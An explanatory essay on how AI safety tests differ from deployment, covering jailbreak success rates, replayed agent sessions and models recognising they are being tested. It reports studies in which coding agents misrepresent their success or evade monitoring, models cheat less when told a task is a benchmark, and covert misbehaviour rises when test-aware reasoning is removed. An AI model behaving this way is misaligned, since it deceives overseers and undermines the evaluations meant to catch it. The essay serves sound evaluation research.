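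WildChat did much worse on the six kinds of misbehavior most relevant to agents, which are models that carry out longer tasks with tools. One of the six is claiming to have finished work that the model hasn't done. Sheahan and Carroll write that the errors for these six were about 37 times as large as for the other kinds. This is hard to reconcile with their average error of 3.6 across all eight kinds, since six of the eight are the agentic ones. Perhaps a few very large errors account for most of the 37, and the 3.6 was averaged differently. WildChat's worse performance here isn't surprising, because about two thirds of its conversations have at most two user messages, and 3% consist of a greeting.

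Records of real agent work would be a better starting point. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 sessions with coding agents, partly from a public data set. The agent seriously misrepresented its success in about 2% of sessions and evaded monitoring in about 2%. To replay such a session, a tester also has to reproduce the files and services that the agent used. Williams and colleagues had a language model imitate these files and services, and asked a second model to pick the real session from a pair. At first, the second model wrongly picked the simulated session only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would give, when the imitating model could consult the original session, the code, earlier tool results and read-only copies of network services.

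An outside tester who wants a jailbreak rate could find jailbreaks in WildChat and replay them on a new model. Piet and colleagues found jailbreaks in 0.3% of the conversations in part of the collection. At that rate, 100,000 conversations would contain about 300. But people wrote these prompts for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so replaying them would mainly show how the new model handles older jailbreaks.

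### When a model recognizes a test

A test can also differ from deployment because of test awareness, which is when a model recognizes that it is being tested. Williams and colleagues gave transcripts to a separate copy of GPT-5.2 and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It classified 98.9% to 100% of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replays. It seemed to rely largely on obvious signs such as exam-style questions. In most of the real conversations it mistook for tests, people were trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

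A model that can recognize a test when asked may not think about being tested while it works. The researchers also counted how often GPT-5.2's written reasoning dealt with how someone might be overseeing or grading it. This happened in 62% of transcripts from tests for scheming, which look for covert pursuit of the model's own goals, but in only 1.5% of transcripts from a mathematics competition, although GPT-5.2 had recognized nearly all of those as tests too. In real conversations the figure was 0.12%.

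A model's written reasoning may not show that it is aware of being tested. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that most of the open models it examined almost never mentioned being tested, and warns that monitoring a model's output will miss any awareness the model acts on but doesn't express. In *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, Chow (June 2026) reported that test awareness in Chinese models had risen from almost none to nearly the level of American models within a few months.

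A model can react only to its input, so test awareness can change a jailbreak's success rate only when the test inputs differ from real ones, for example because the generator's stories are too tidy or the system prompt is missing. If the company sends exactly the text that a customer pasted, with the same system prompt and earlier messages, the prompt has the same probability of success in the test as in deployment, even if Model A treats it as a likely test.

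The company can look for such differences by mixing 100 of its variants with 100 real attempts and asking a capable model to sort them. If the model gets about half right, it has found no usable differences. If it gets 90% right, the company should read its explanations and correct the features that distinguish the variants. *Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations* lists making tests resemble deployment as a remedy, along with keeping information about tests out of the training data and suppressing a model's awareness that it is being tested.

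### Why the direction of the bias is uncertain

Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied how six models acted as agents when they met a warning, a restriction or an obstacle during a long task. All six handled these situations properly less often in the safety tests than in comparable situations in real use. One might expect the opposite, because a model that recognizes a test might behave better in it and so look too safe.

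The models' beliefs about a test's purpose seem to matter more than whether they recognized it as a test. The gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong purpose in their reasoning. When the researchers told agents only that they were in a test, performance did not change significantly. Telling them the correct purpose shifted performance substantially, and telling them an incorrect one shifted it substantially in the opposite direction. An agent that thinks a test is about finishing the task might ignore a warning that it would respect in deployment.

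The experiment shows that a stated purpose can change behavior, but it doesn't prove that mistaken beliefs caused the whole gap, since the test situations may also have been harder than the real ones. The subjects were agents facing obstacles, so the result may not apply to a chat model asked for fraud instructions.

*Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* examined the reasoning that the open model Qwen3-32B wrote about prompts from the FORTRESS collection. When the reasoning treated a prompt as a test of instruction-following, the model complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often than when it treated the prompt as someone testing its limits. A jailbreak test that looks like a creative writing exercise could therefore make Model A seem less safe, and one that looks like a safety test could make it seem safer.

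Other results fit the usual expectation that models misbehave less when they recognize a test. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, added a line to a task that tempts models to cheat, saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behavior. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's hardly changed (57% to 53%). The post calls these findings very tentative, and they come from a single task. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a researcher describes removing passages about being tested from a model's reasoning, after which covert misbehavior increased. In both cases, a test the model recognized would have understated the problem.

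The company can't assume that its test overstates the success rate in deployment, or that it understates it. To check whether Model A's beliefs about the test affect the result, the company can send it several versions of each variant, with an added line that mentions a safety test, a writing test or no test. If the success rate barely changes between versions, those beliefs probably matter little. A large difference would show that they can matter, but the company would still have to compare the variants with real attempts to learn which way its ordinary test is biased.

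### What makes a test rate too high

Selection is the most common reason to expect a lower rate in deployment than in the test. If the team kept only variants that worked on Model A, it can measure the effect of selection by generating new variants with the same procedure, keeping them all, and testing them alongside the old ones. In the earlier example, the selected variants succeeded on 45% of new tries and the unselected ones on 30%. Selection accounts for the 15-point difference because everything else is the same.

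A test that gives equal space to common and rare tricks will also overstate the success rate if the rare ones work better. The company can correct for this by reweighting the old results to match the mix of attempts in its logs. In the example of copied, edited and rewritten prompts, this lowered the rate from 29% to 9.5%. If the deployment rate is near 9.5%, the equal weighting probably explains the gap, but if it is 3%, something else must be wrong too.

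The test rate is too high if the judge counts answers that wouldn't help anyone commit a crime as successful jailbreaks. The deployment rate may not have the same error if a stricter team reviews the logs. To check, the company can take flagged responses from both the test and the logs, remove anything that shows their origin, and have the same people read them in random order. If they confirmed 60% of the flagged test responses and 90% of those from the logs, much of the difference between the two rates would come from how the company counts.

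### What makes a test rate too low

People who attack a deployed model can learn from its refusals, while the prompts in a fixed test stay the same. The company may be able to see this learning in its logs. When a test repeats fixed prompts, the chance of success falls from one try to the next because the easiest requests succeed early and drop out. If the chance stays level or rises over customers' successive attempts, the customers are probably improving their prompts. The same pattern can arise if customers with the weakest prompts give up first, so the company should also read some of the conversations. Before release, it can let some testers see Model A's replies as they make a fixed number of tries, and compare their results with those of testers who must write all their prompts in advance.

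A repair can also fit the tested variants too closely, as happened to a lesser degree with the classifier in *Rapid Response*. To check, the company can divide real attempts into those that resemble its training variants and those that don't, and compare each group's success rate before and after the repair. If success falls from 30% to 2% in the first group but only to 25% in the second, the repair has mostly taught Model A to recognize the training stories.

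However, fixes based on known failures can also help beyond those failures. After incidents with a model built for long tasks, OpenAI paused the model's internal use and turned the failures it had seen into tests. It found that improving on these tests led to safer behavior in deployment. The improvement may have carried over because the tests came from real use, so a company that trains only on its generator's output may not get the same result.

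A test of fictional framing also doesn't measure families that nobody has included. To find them, the company has to search Model A's responses for forbidden content, whatever the prompts looked like, and then sort the successful prompts by trick. Williams and colleagues used software to look for new kinds of misalignment in a similar way. Their search would have discovered calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release, which is encouraging, but this is only one case and the behavior was fairly common. They had about 700,000 conversations and assumed that the search would find any new kind that appeared at least ten times, so they could rule out only kinds more common than about 3 in 100,000. The company's fictional framings succeed in 0.6 of every 100,000 conversations, so a sample of that size would contain about four successes, and the search could miss the entire family.

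Finally, a test that sends each prompt once will understate how many customers eventually succeed, since they can try again. The company can use its logs to calculate both the share of attempts that succeed and the share of customers who get a forbidden answer within a day. If the first matches the test result and the second is much higher, the test measured single attempts correctly but doesn't show how often customers succeed when they keep trying.

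### Errors that cancel each other

A forecast can also match the deployment rate by accident. Williams and colleagues point out that errors from the test setup and errors from changes in what users send can partly cancel. The same can happen between kinds of prompt, as in this invented comparison for Model A:

| Kind of prompt | Share of attempts | Forecast | After release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied | 80% | 5% | 2% |
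| Lightly edited | 15% | 20% | 20% |
| Rewritten | 5% | 50% | 90% |
| All attempts | 100% | 9.5% | 9.1% |

The overall forecast looks very accurate, even though customers who write their own prompts succeed almost twice as often as the test predicted and copied prompts succeed less often than it predicted, perhaps because the company blocked some of the popular ones. If the mix later changes to 64% copied, 18% edited and 18% rewritten, the test would predict a success rate of 15.8%, but the actual rate would be 21.1%.

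The company should therefore compare the rates for each kind of prompt, although it will have little data on the rare ones. Ten million conversations would contain about 200 attempts with fictional framing, and only ten of those would use rewritten prompts. If nine of the ten succeed, the 95% Wilson interval runs from 60% to 98%. This interval is very wide but excludes the 50% forecast, so even ten attempts can show that the test's forecast was wrong for this group.

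The company also has to choose the comparison period carefully. Williams and colleagues found that misbehavior rates often varied more from week to week within a single OpenAI model than between successive models. Updates to the system prompt may explain some of this. If the company compares a forecast based on one week with results from another, it may mistake a change in its customers or product for a flaw in the test. It can avoid this by recording every update and replaying the same set of old attempts each week. Because the replayed attempts stay the same, a change in their results would suggest that the product has changed. If the rate changes only in new conversations, that would suggest a change in the customers.
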